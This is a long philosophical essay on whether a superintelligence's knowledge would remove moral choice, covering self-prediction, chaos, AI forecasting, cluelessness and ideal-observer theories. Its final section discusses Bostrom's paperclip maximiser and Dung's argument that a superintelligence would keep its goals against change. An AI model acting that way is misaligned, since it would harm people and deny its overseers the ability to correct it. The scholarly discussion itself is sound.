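Most agents aren't like Bob. If the woman learns that she is going to visit her sister, she may be pleased and go. A superintelligence that wanted to do whatever was best would have no reason to do something worse just because it had predicted its own choice. Its prediction could then be correct, so the argument about Bob doesn't rule out its knowing what it will do.

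### Why predicting a decision may take longer than making it

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) gives a reason why even a cooperative agent might not know its decisions in advance. He treats a decider as a computer program that receives a question and answers yes or no. He assumes only that a computer could in principle simulate how people decide. Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish running. It follows that no general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one.

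Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd adds a second proof, in which every decider has a limited time and silence counts as no. The answers form a table with a row for each decider, a column for each question, and a yes or no in every box. If a forecaster could work out any box within the time limit, someone could use it to build a contrary decider, like Bob. When this decider receives question 12, it works out how decider 12 would answer and gives the opposite answer, and it does the same for every other number. But the contrary decider has its own number, and when it receives the question with that number, it has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no forecaster can always finish in time.

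Lloyd concludes that an agent can't in general know what it will decide without going through a process at least as long as the decision. He writes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

Lloyd turns this into a test that agents can give themselves. An agent asks whether it makes decisions, whether a computer could simulate its reasoning, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its own decisions. An agent that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat would fail, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system would pass, and a superintelligence presumably would too.

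He says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, which goes beyond what he has proved. His proof shows only that a method that works for every decider and every question must sometimes be too slow. Many decisions could still be easy to foresee. For example, a superintelligence could probably tell in advance that it wouldn't sell its data centre for a pound.

Other people may also foresee a decision when the decider doesn't. When Lloyd had lunch with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. He accepts that a neuroscientist might likewise read a decision from someone's brain before that person knew it.

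Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, doubt that the speed of a prediction affects freedom. They imagine a cook called John, who makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup on mornings when he remembers his late Canadian wife. The night before, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, and a computer locked in a safe simulates what he will do. The simulation may finish before or after breakfast, and Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom can't depend on when it finishes.

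They seem to be right about freedom, but the timing does matter for deliberation, because a prediction can take away John's reason to deliberate only if he reads it before he decides. If the prediction stays locked in the safe until after breakfast, he can still deliberate about whether to have an omelette.

Krumm and Müller are more interested in whether the computer has to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to predict his breakfast correctly. They conjecture that a successful prediction usually requires a step-by-step copy of the process, although they haven't been able to prove it. If they are right, a superintelligence that ran a copy of itself to find out what it would do wouldn't avoid deliberation, because the copy would have to weigh the reasons and reach a decision. The original would then read the result, much as a person might check her diary for a decision she made earlier.

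To be certain of all its future acts, a superintelligence would also have to foresee everything that might affect them, which the case of the pinball machine suggests would be hard. But even if it knew an enormous amount about the world, it could still have decisions to make. Suppose it knew all of medicine and the full history of both patients who need the only donated kidney. It could still deliberate about which of them to choose, as long as it wasn't already certain what it would decide. Baker's argument requires only that an agent not know what it is going to do, and that could be true of an agent that knew far more about everything else than any human does.

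## The pinball machine: what a superintelligence still could not know

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a mind that knew the position of everything in the universe at one moment and the forces acting on it. If this mind could also do the calculations, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, past or future. If a singularity produced such a mind, step 2 of the argument from human limits would hold for ignorance of facts.

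In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no superintelligence could be like this. They grant it unlimited memory and computing power, but it still has to measure where things are, and every measurement is slightly off. In a chaotic system, these small errors grow exponentially. The atmosphere is the usual example. Computer simulations predict the weather well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year.

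### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly this happens in a much simpler case, where a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible. Suppose she knows the ball's speed and direction exactly, but her measurement of its position is off to one side by a tiny distance, d.

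1. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface has a slightly different slope from the one she expected. The difference in angle is at least d divided by the disk's radius.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the error in its direction after the bounce is twice as large.
3. The ball then travels at least 5 cm to the next disk, and its real path moves further and further from the predicted one. When it arrives, the error is at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 times d, or 5d.
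4. The same thing happens at every disk, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

If the first error is the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, then after twelve bounces it is about 244 million times as large, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre might miss it altogether. The error is also nearly the width of a standard pinball, which is about 2.7 cm, and after one more bounce it is more than four times that width.

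Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Heninger calculates only the last row of this table, and the other rows come from applying his factor of five to larger starting errors.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair | 4 |
| A hundred times smaller | 7 |
| A hundred times smaller again | 10 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

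Each row is a hundred times more precise than the one above it, but the player gains only two or three bounces, because three bounces multiply an error by 125.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics rules out anything better than atomic precision, which is probably too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but the limit matters less for heavy objects. A rough calculation for an 80-gram steel ball suggests that the principle would allow a measurement ten million times finer than an atom. Because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, this would add only about ten bounces to the prediction, and the jostling atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the measurement long before it became that precise. The limit may not be exactly twelve bounces, but it is still small, and thinking harder won't raise it because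 the geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass.

AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic system's motion often remain predictable, which is why people can plan a beach holiday for July without knowing which days will be wet. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

A superintelligence that ran a dam couldn't know in March which days in June it would open the gates, because that would depend on the rain. It would therefore lack the certainty that Baker's argument requires.

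### Other things that intelligence might not reveal

Chaos is only one obstacle to knowledge. Another is time, because some questions have answers that anyone could work out from the available facts, but only after an impossibly long calculation. Suppose a man encrypts his will with a random key of 256 binary digits and dies without telling anyone the key. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. A more intelligent machine might find a flaw in the encryption, since nobody has proved that there isn't one. Intelligence can overcome this limit wherever such a shortcut exists. A nearly right answer is also often good enough. A hospital may never find the best possible rota for two hundred nurses, but the nurses probably wouldn't notice the difference between that and a very good one.

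Other facts have left too little evidence behind. If a woman who died in 1850 forgave her brother in her last hour and told nobody, whatever changed in her brain has long since decayed. Intelligence helps as long as some trace remains. DNA on an old coat, for example, can identify a murderer decades after the police gave up. But once the traces are gone, or too scattered for anyone to collect, the remaining evidence fits both possibilities, and no amount of reasoning can show whether she forgave him.

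People also hide things and respond to what others expect of them. A superintelligence would presumably be good at catching liars, but if it announced that a bank would fail on Friday, the customers would withdraw their money on Thursday. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that an agent can make itself unpredictable by basing its decisions on randomness its opponent can't influence. Someone who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors will win about as often as she loses, however intelligent her opponent is. And if a singularity produced several superintelligences, each would face rivals as good at hiding things as it was at finding them.

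Human behaviour might be partly unpredictable even without randomness. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of what people do impossible to predict. But they admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

Finally, two theories may fit the same evidence. A better scientist may think of an experiment that separates them, but not if they predict the same result for every possible experiment. One example with some moral importance is a lobster in boiling water. Two theories of consciousness may agree about its every nerve signal and movement but disagree about whether it feels pain. A superintelligence could know everything about the lobster's nervous system and still be unsure whether the cook was hurting it. It might find an argument that settles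 the matter, but more facts about lobsters wouldn't be enough.

Greater intelligence therefore helps most when the evidence exists but nobody has put it together, and much less when the evidence is missing.

### Plans that don't need a forecast

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post objected that a superintelligence wouldn't need to predict chaotic systems to be extremely powerful. One observed that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another suggested that a sensible owner would ask a superintelligence for plans that didn't rely on predictions it couldn't make.

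Heninger's own account of expert pinball supports them. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill. But in the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader replied that control usually works this way, and that "Only a fool puts himself into situations where he must perform like a genius". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the related point that such arguments would apply equally to humans, yet humans achieve a great deal in a chaotic world.

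Another commenter goes further and argues that chaotic systems can be steered, because a very small push can have a large effect. With a weak magnet under the table, an agent could correct the ball's path after every bounce and keep it among the disks for hours. The agent would know where the ball was going because it was controlling the path. This works only while the agent keeps watching and correcting, and nobody else is using a magnet to move the ball.

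These are good answers to anyone who hopes that chaos will keep a superintelligence weak, but they don't help step 2, which is about knowledge. A family that packs umbrellas still doesn't know whether it will rain. Planning for several possible futures can also raise moral questions that a reliable forecast would remove. If nobody knows how high the worst flood of the century will be, a town has to decide how much to spend on a sea wall and how much danger it is fair to leave for the people behind it.

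### How well AI predicts world events

Elections and oil prices are a better test of prediction than pinball because they affect more of what people care about. AI has improved very quickly at predicting them. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

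In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extending a data series.

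Good Judgment, a company whose business is superforecasting, disputes this. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters well ahead on those questions in April, by about 0.039 to 0.059. Its later *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving machines with human forecasts made in 2024. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat. According to *The copier line*, the human score on questions from prediction platforms is based on only 57 questions.

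The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to its professional forecasters and to AI systems. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a score below zero means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 over 99 questions for spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for that summer. Differences as small as the last two could easily be due to chance. The best individual humans still had an advantage in the summer, but the number of professionals who beat every bot had fallen from nine in the spring to four. In February, Metaculus (2026) had published a projection that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

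On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to humans and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, had spent less than 150 hours on it. It also notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and that the cup covers only about four months.

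Longer forecasts remain largely untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other gaps, including predicting what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before that post, AI systems did much worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which the post counts as one of their failures.

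An AI that matched the best human forecasters would still be far from omniscient. Someone would score 0.081 by always giving a probability of about 72% to whatever then happened. But the limit on predicting human affairs may be higher than the limit on predicting pinball. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill let them forecast five times as far ahead, and nobody knows how much further ahead a superintelligence could forecast.

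### Which ignorance matters morally

Nobody has a duty to know where a pinball will go, but similar uncertainty affects every moral choice. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) shows this in *Cluelessness* with the example of stopping on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. So a different child is born, everything that child does is partly a consequence of helping the old lady, and one of the child's descendants might be a murderous dictator.

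Greaves rejects some philosophers' hope that such effects fade like ripples on a pond, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If a man tosses a coin 10,000 times and steps forward for heads and back for tails, he will end up about 80 steps from where he started on average. The more effects an act has, the larger their total is likely to be, for better or worse. So the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady probably matter more than the help itself, and nobody can be much more than 50% sure that history will go better because of it.

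We can still have a reason to help the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probability, so they make no difference to the decision, and we are left with the benefit of getting her safely across the road.

James Lenman objected that this kind of reasoning relies on a false principle, that possibilities deserve equal probability whenever there is no more reason to believe one than another. If someone is about to take an unknown book from a shelf, the principle seems to make the probability that it is red both a half (red or not red) and a tenth (if there are ten possible colours). Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions but thinks that some uses of it are obviously reasonable, such as giving a coin an equal chance of landing heads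 or tails. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes how she separates harmless cases from troubling ones and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. She still seems to be right about the old lady, since it is hard to think of any reason why helpfulness should produce more dictators than rudeness.

If so, a superintelligence could know no more than we do about the distant effects of a few seconds' delay, and it need not worry about this ignorance when deciding what to do.

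Greaves finds other cases more worrying. Charities that distribute bednets against malaria can estimate how many children's lives they save. But those children will grow up and have children, and parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die. The effects on population could be larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide good health care. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so we can't assume they cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

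A superintelligence could reduce uncertainty about the indirect effects of aid by studying how birth rates respond when fewer children die, or whether governments close clinics where charities open them. But it would also act on a larger scale. A donor who pays for a hundred nets has almost no effect on a country's population, whereas an agent that ended malaria within a year would change families and governments across a continent. Because this would create conditions unlike those in which anyone had collected the evidence, the agent's power could add to the uncertainty that matters. There is no general reason to expect its intelligence to remove more of that uncertainty than its power adds.

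Knowing more would also make the agent responsible for more. Nobody would blame the person who helped the old lady for a dictator two centuries later. But if a superintelligence could have predicted that its malaria programme would lead clinics to close, it couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't known.

Many everyday moral questions are hard because people lack a fact that somebody could find out. A doctor could learn from a patient's genes how he will probably react to a drug. A jury could learn from a phone's records who was driving. Even AI much less capable than a superintelligence might supply facts like these, so step 2 is right that technology could remove much of the ignorance that makes choices difficult now. But often the most it could supply is a probability. The daughter wondering whether her father can go on living alone might learn that he has an 8% chance of a serious fall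 in the next year. That would help her, but she still wouldn't know whether he would fall, and she would have to decide whether keeping his own house and garden was worth the risk.

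## Hare's archangel: whether complete information settles what is right

Suppose the daughter who is deciding whether her father can go on living alone knew for certain whether he would fall, how he would feel in a care home and how much he would miss his garden. If moral choice needs ignorance, this knowledge would make her decision less of a moral choice. Many moral philosophers would instead expect her to decide better. They think people judge badly because they know too little, favour themselves and run out of time, so a judge without these faults would be the best possible.

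### Judges who know everything

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Smith imagined a human version of such a judge. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Smith thought people arrive at the idea because they want to deserve praise, not just to receive it, but notice that their neighbours are often biased or badly informed. So they imagine an "impartial spectator", a well-informed bystander with nothing at stake, and ask what he would think of them.

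The American philosopher Roderick Firth idealized the judge much further in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, to call an action wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what everyone experiences. It is consistent, has no stake in the matter and no special feelings about the people concerned, and is otherwise normal. Firth thought any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God".

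He restricted the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts to avoid circularity. If the observer already knew which actions were wrong, the theory would explain wrongness by appealing to somebody's knowledge of wrongness.

On theories like Firth's, actions are right because the observer would approve of them, as Kawall (2006) puts it in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. The observer doesn't detect a rightness that was already there. Such theories fit some ordinary habits. People with a moral problem often ask a friend who knows the situation and has nothing to gain, and they may drop an opinion when they realise it rested on a mistake or on self-interest. Baker's objection to omniscient, perfectly rational agents may also apply to some of these theories.

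### The archangel and the prole

R. M. Hare had a more detailed account of what perfect knowledge would do for a moral thinker. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) begins with a dilemma. Hare has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river, and then a lifelong friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. Hare thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round. Even if he chooses his friend, he will feel bad about the children.

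He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of moral thinking. Intuitive thinking uses simple principles that people learn as they grow up, such as keeping promises. The principles have to be simple because nobody could learn very complicated ones, and because no two situations are exactly alike. Someone without any principles would be like a driver who had to work out at every moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake. The principles also guard against self-deception, since a man in trouble can easily persuade himself that a lie would help him a great deal and hardly hurt anyone.

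When two principles conflict, more intuition won't help. Hare says people then need critical thinking, which relies only on the facts and the logic of moral words. In his own case it goes like this:

1. If Hare judges that he ought to show his friend the colleges, he has to accept the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which he is somebody else.
2. In one of these situations he is the friend, and in others he is one of the children. To imagine really being them, he has to give their wishes the weight he would give his own.
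3. He can therefore accept only the judgement that does the best, all in all, for everybody involved.

Critical thinking thus leads to a form of utilitarianism, on which people should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, giving stronger preferences more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* reports that many philosophers doubted whether the logic of "ought" could commit anyone to so much.

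In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare assigned the two kinds of thinking to two imaginary characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he can do without intuitive principles. The prole can't think critically at all and depends on principles picked up from others. Hare thought everyone has to learn when to play each role. According to *John Hare's God's Command*, Moral Apologetics' summary of a book by Hare's son, Hare introduced the archangel to avoid talking about God, but sometimes acknowledged that he was doing so anyway.

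Hare's theory gives the argument from human limits some support, but not enough, because on his view those limits explain why people need rules and a conscience, not why they have obligations. In another of his examples, he is smuggling a woman called Fräulein Schmidt through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, and a guard asks what is in the trunk. He is sure that he ought to lie, yet he feels guilty when he does, and he says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. The guilt makes sense for someone who may later be tempted to tell a worse lie. An archangel would have no use for it, or for a simple rule against lying, but he would have the same reason to lie to the guard, because Fräulein Schmidt would be in the same danger.

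Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, objected that nobody can combine the two roles. A man who sees a lie as shameful can't at the same time regard his sense of shame as a useful device for producing good results. This is a difficulty for people, who have to switch between the roles, but not for the archangel, who has only one. Williams's objection still suggests what the archangel might lack. He would keep a promise to a child whenever that was best for everyone, but would never think that he owed it to the child because he had promised.

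### Whether one mind could hold all the evidence

If right actions are those that an all-knowing observer would approve of, Kawall argues, people who don't know everything can still find out what is right, because they only have to predict the observer's reactions. A zoologist who can't echolocate can likewise predict what a bat will do. Nobody has given a reason to think that the observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible.

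David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a harder problem in the mid-1990s. They were criticising the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully knew what each of her possible lives would be like. It isn't enough for her to read descriptions of these lives, because some things have to be experienced. Sobel considered two ways in which she might experience them all:

- She could live the lives one after another and remember them. But her memories would then change the later lives. Someone who remembers twenty years in a city bank can't find out what it is like to be a villager who has never imagined living anywhere else.
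- She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then remember the villager's contentment and the banker's ambition, but it isn't clear whose values she should use to compare them.

Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their personalities. A mind that could appreciate every possible life from the inside might be so unlike the person it was supposed to advise that the person would have no reason to care what it wanted.

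Sobel and Rosati were writing about a person's own good, but the problem is worse for someone who has to judge everybody's good. Hare says he can't know what suffering will be like for other people unless he knows what it is like to suffer like that. The archangel also has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who feels like doing something but doesn't do it, and another who does it without noticing any wish to. There may be no answer to which of them has the stronger preference.

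These are good objections to defining what is right by reference to a single perfect mind, but they don't count against knowing more. A nurse who has had the operation herself usually understands her patients better than one who hasn't, even if no nurse could have had every operation. If no mind can contain all human experience, a superintelligence can't either, so step 2 of the argument from human limits would be false for this kind of ignorance.

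### One dose and two patients

Suppose the archangel can overcome all these difficulties. Two patients of the same age will die this week without a drug, and the hospital has only one dose. The drug would give A ten more years and B eight. The years would be equally good, and the figures already allow for the effects on everybody else. But A has had a happy life, and B has spent most of hers ill and poor.

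One view is that the dose should do as much good as possible. Ten years are more than eight, so A should get it.

Another view, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, is that a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. Suppose that a year for B counts *w* times as much as a year for A. Her eight years then count as 8*w*, and she should get the dose if 8*w* is more than A's 10, or *w* is more than 1.25. If *w* is 1.5, for example, her years count as 12 and she should get the dose, but if *w* is 1.1, they count as 8.8 and A should get it.

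The archangel can know everything about A and B and still have to decide how large *w* should be, because their medical records don't contain its value. If he discovered that the drug would give B eleven years, both views would favour her, but that would be a different case. Two archangels who agreed about every fact in the original case could still disagree about who should get the dose.

Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, calls this kind of doubt "pure" moral uncertainty, because it doesn't come from uncertainty about anything else. She also discusses a well-known and quite different case, in which a doctor can give a patient a drug that will help him without curing him, or another that may cure him or kill him. The risky drug would cure him, but the doctor has no way of knowing that. If somebody told her, she would know what to do, but no such information would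 help the doctor with the single dose.

Hare would disagree. He would say that the archangel should imagine being A and then being B, and will prefer the ten years if he gives their wishes equal weight. For him, someone who insists on giving priority to B merely has a moral ideal, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare treats ideals as preferences like any others. He considers it a kind of egoism if she lets her ideal override what other people want more strongly.

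That seems unfair to her, since she gains nothing if B gets the dose and would say the same if she were A. Imagining the two lives in turn also creates a problem. If one person were going to live both lives, she would sensibly take the longer extension, because she would enjoy A's happy years as well as suffer B's bad ones. But B will never enjoy them. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained that utilitarians treat separate people as if they were one person. Ben-Moshe argues that Smith's impartial spectator avoids this mistake because he compares people's interests without merging them. So Smith's judge might give the dose to B while Hare's gave it to A, even though both were impartial and fully informed.

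Ben-Moshe mentions the philosopher Thomas Carson's compromise, that all ideal observers might agree about some moral issues but not others. They would presumably all condemn a doctor who poured the dose down the sink, but there might be no single right answer about whether A or B should have it.

### If there is a moral truth to know

Some philosophers would object that there is a true answer to whether the dose should go to A or B, whatever any observer would think. An omniscient agent would therefore know it. Firth's observer might not, but only because Firth deliberately left moral facts out of its knowledge.

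If this view is correct, omniscience would remove ignorance of what is right. The doctor would no longer have to deliberate about which patient should get the dose, but she would still have to give it to the right one. She might be tempted to favour A because they were at school together, or because A's family had offered to pay for a new wing. As the case of Elbert's infallible conscience shows, a person who knows what she ought to do is still free not to do it. The doctor would also still have many decisions to make that morality leaves open, such as whether to spend Sunday gardening or at the cinema.

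A superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient, so it would have to discover the truth about the dose. Studying the patients for longer wouldn't help. It might think of an argument that no human philosopher has thought of, one so good that everyone accepted it, but nobody knows whether such an argument exists. Until the superintelligence found one, it would be as unsure as the doctor, or else confident without good reason.

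Hicks argues that people who are morally uncertain sometimes ought to act differently from people with perfect moral knowledge. She thinks morality can't require someone to act on a reason she can't recognise as a reason, but it can require her to take steps towards recognising it. Her example is a woman who can't bring herself to make peace with an enemy and perhaps ought to see a therapist first. Similarly, a doctor who had until Friday to give somebody the dose might have a duty to spend Thursday talking to colleagues who disagreed with her. An agent that already knew the answer wouldn't have that duty. So moral uncertainty creates some obligations, but the obligation to the patients doesn't come from it.

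### People who would rather not know

A doctor who wanted A to have the dose could make things easier for herself by not reading B's file. Many people seem to do something like this. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked players to choose payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. In the basic version, 74% of players chose $5 each over $6 for themselves and $1 for their partner.

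In another version, the players knew they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what their partners would get. The partners' payments might be the same as in the basic version, or they might be the other way round, in which case the $6 option was better for both. The two possibilities were equally likely, and players could find out which was real by clicking a button for free. Forty-four percent of the players didn't click. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, only 38% of the players chose the equal split.

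Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. People made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

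This is evidence against the idea that ignorance serves morality. The players who didn't click used their ignorance as an excuse, and when the experimenters took it away, more people shared. The kind of knowledge people gain also matters. Kant's woman with the debt learns that God will punish her, which gives her a selfish reason to pay, whereas the players learn that their choice will cost somebody else $4, which gives them an unselfish reason to share.

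The evidence has limits. The players could end their ignorance with a click, but nobody can choose to know everything that will follow from helping an old lady across the road. Like Kosfeld and Falk's game, the experiments don't show why people gave. Someone who shares only because she has run out of excuses may be acting from shame. The information the players lacked was also factual rather than moral. Most probably already thought an equal split was fairer, so the results don't show what would happen if people learned something new about right and wrong.

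### Whether a more intelligent agent would be a better one

Information can improve the behaviour of people who care at least a little about others, but whether a superintelligence would care about anyone is much less clear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. In his best-known example, a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

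*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) considers the objection that more intelligent agents should be better at thinking about morality, as they are about other things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great scientists of the Nazi era supported the regime. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their jobs, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

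Dung's reply, which doesn't depend on history, is that a superintelligence would usually have no reason to change its goals. He accepts that it might be able to change them and might know exactly what morality requires. But a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other team, because he might then help it win. Similarly, an agent that wants only paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if it came to care about people.

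Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks this picture makes goals look too simple. His argument for a more hopeful view has five steps:

1. Nobody could write down a complete definition of even a goal like making paperclips. The programmers would have to say whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold any paper.
2. The superintelligence therefore has to learn what its final goal is. It does so by adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together.
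3. Its goals also have to fit together over time, so it has to share them with its future self. But software can copy and merge with other software, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor.
4. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, between its own goals and those of the people who designed it, or between theirs and everyone else's. To learn what it wants, it has to take everybody's goals into account.
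5. Looking for a way to fit everybody's goals together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen supports step 3 with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would avoid this kind of conflict with itself.

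It may well avoid that, but step 4 requires much more. A burglar can know that he is not deeply different from the people he robs without coming to want what they want. Petersen also quotes Allan Gibbard's objection to other philosophers who derive ethics from coherence. Gibbard imagines a Roman emperor like Caligula whose only goal is to cause as much suffering as possible, and who pursues it with perfect consistency. Even if Petersen is right, his superintelligence would still have to decide whether to combine people's goals by adding them up or by giving priority to the worse off, so it would be no closer to knowing what to do with the single dose. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%, partly because his argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to program exactly.

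Another hopeful argument is that anyone who has suffered knows suffering is bad and can work out that it is just as bad for others. You would probably press a button to spare a stranger terrible pain, even if you would never meet him and would feel no guilt for walking away. Perhaps any conscious agent that knew enough would do the same. But most people who say they would press the button have spent years learning to care about others, so their answers don't show whether knowledge alone would be enough. Žižek's sadist knows exactly what his victim feels, and that knowledge may only add to his pleasure. The argument also doesn't apply to a superintelligence that feels nothing.

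The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence was bound to find the right moral answers even if its builders knew nothing about morality. In an essay in Read the Sequences, he explains why he changed his mind. A machine has to follow some particular method to work out what is right, and a programmer who claimed to know nothing about morality would have no reason to expect one method to work better than another. He now thinks people have to start from what they already believe, for instance that joy is better than sorrow, and be ready to revise it.

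*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, finds no good reason to assume that a superintelligence would be kind. Dung reaches much the same conclusion for an almost opposite reason, worrying that a superintelligence would keep whatever goals it had. The chapter follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in arguing that greater intelligence needs greater autonomy. Humans can override the goals evolution gave them, for example by deciding not to have children. A machine that could solve problems people can't would need at least as much freedom to set its own goals, and some of these might be bad for people.

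Dung and the chapter can't both be right about how firmly a superintelligence would hold on to its goals. But even the most hopeful estimate from these writers, Petersen's 30%, leaves a 70% chance that intelligence alone would not be enough.

### Being a moral agent and being a good one

A selfish superintelligence would be a disaster, but it wouldn't be the end of ethics. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and many moral agents are bad. People blame a burglar, but not a fox that takes a chicken, because the burglar could have cared that what he took belonged to somebody else.

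Hicks's account of what it takes to respond to a reason helps show where a superintelligence might fall short. In her example, to respond to her cat's illness, she has to notice that the cat is sick, see that this matters, and see that it counts in favour of giving the cat its medicine. She also has to care enough for it to affect what she does, and to respond well she has to judge how important it is compared with everything else. Apart from the caring, a superintelligence might do all of this better than any human. If it couldn't care about moral reasons at all, it would be more like the fox than the burglar, however much it knew. If it could care but didn't, it would be a moral agent, but a very bad one.

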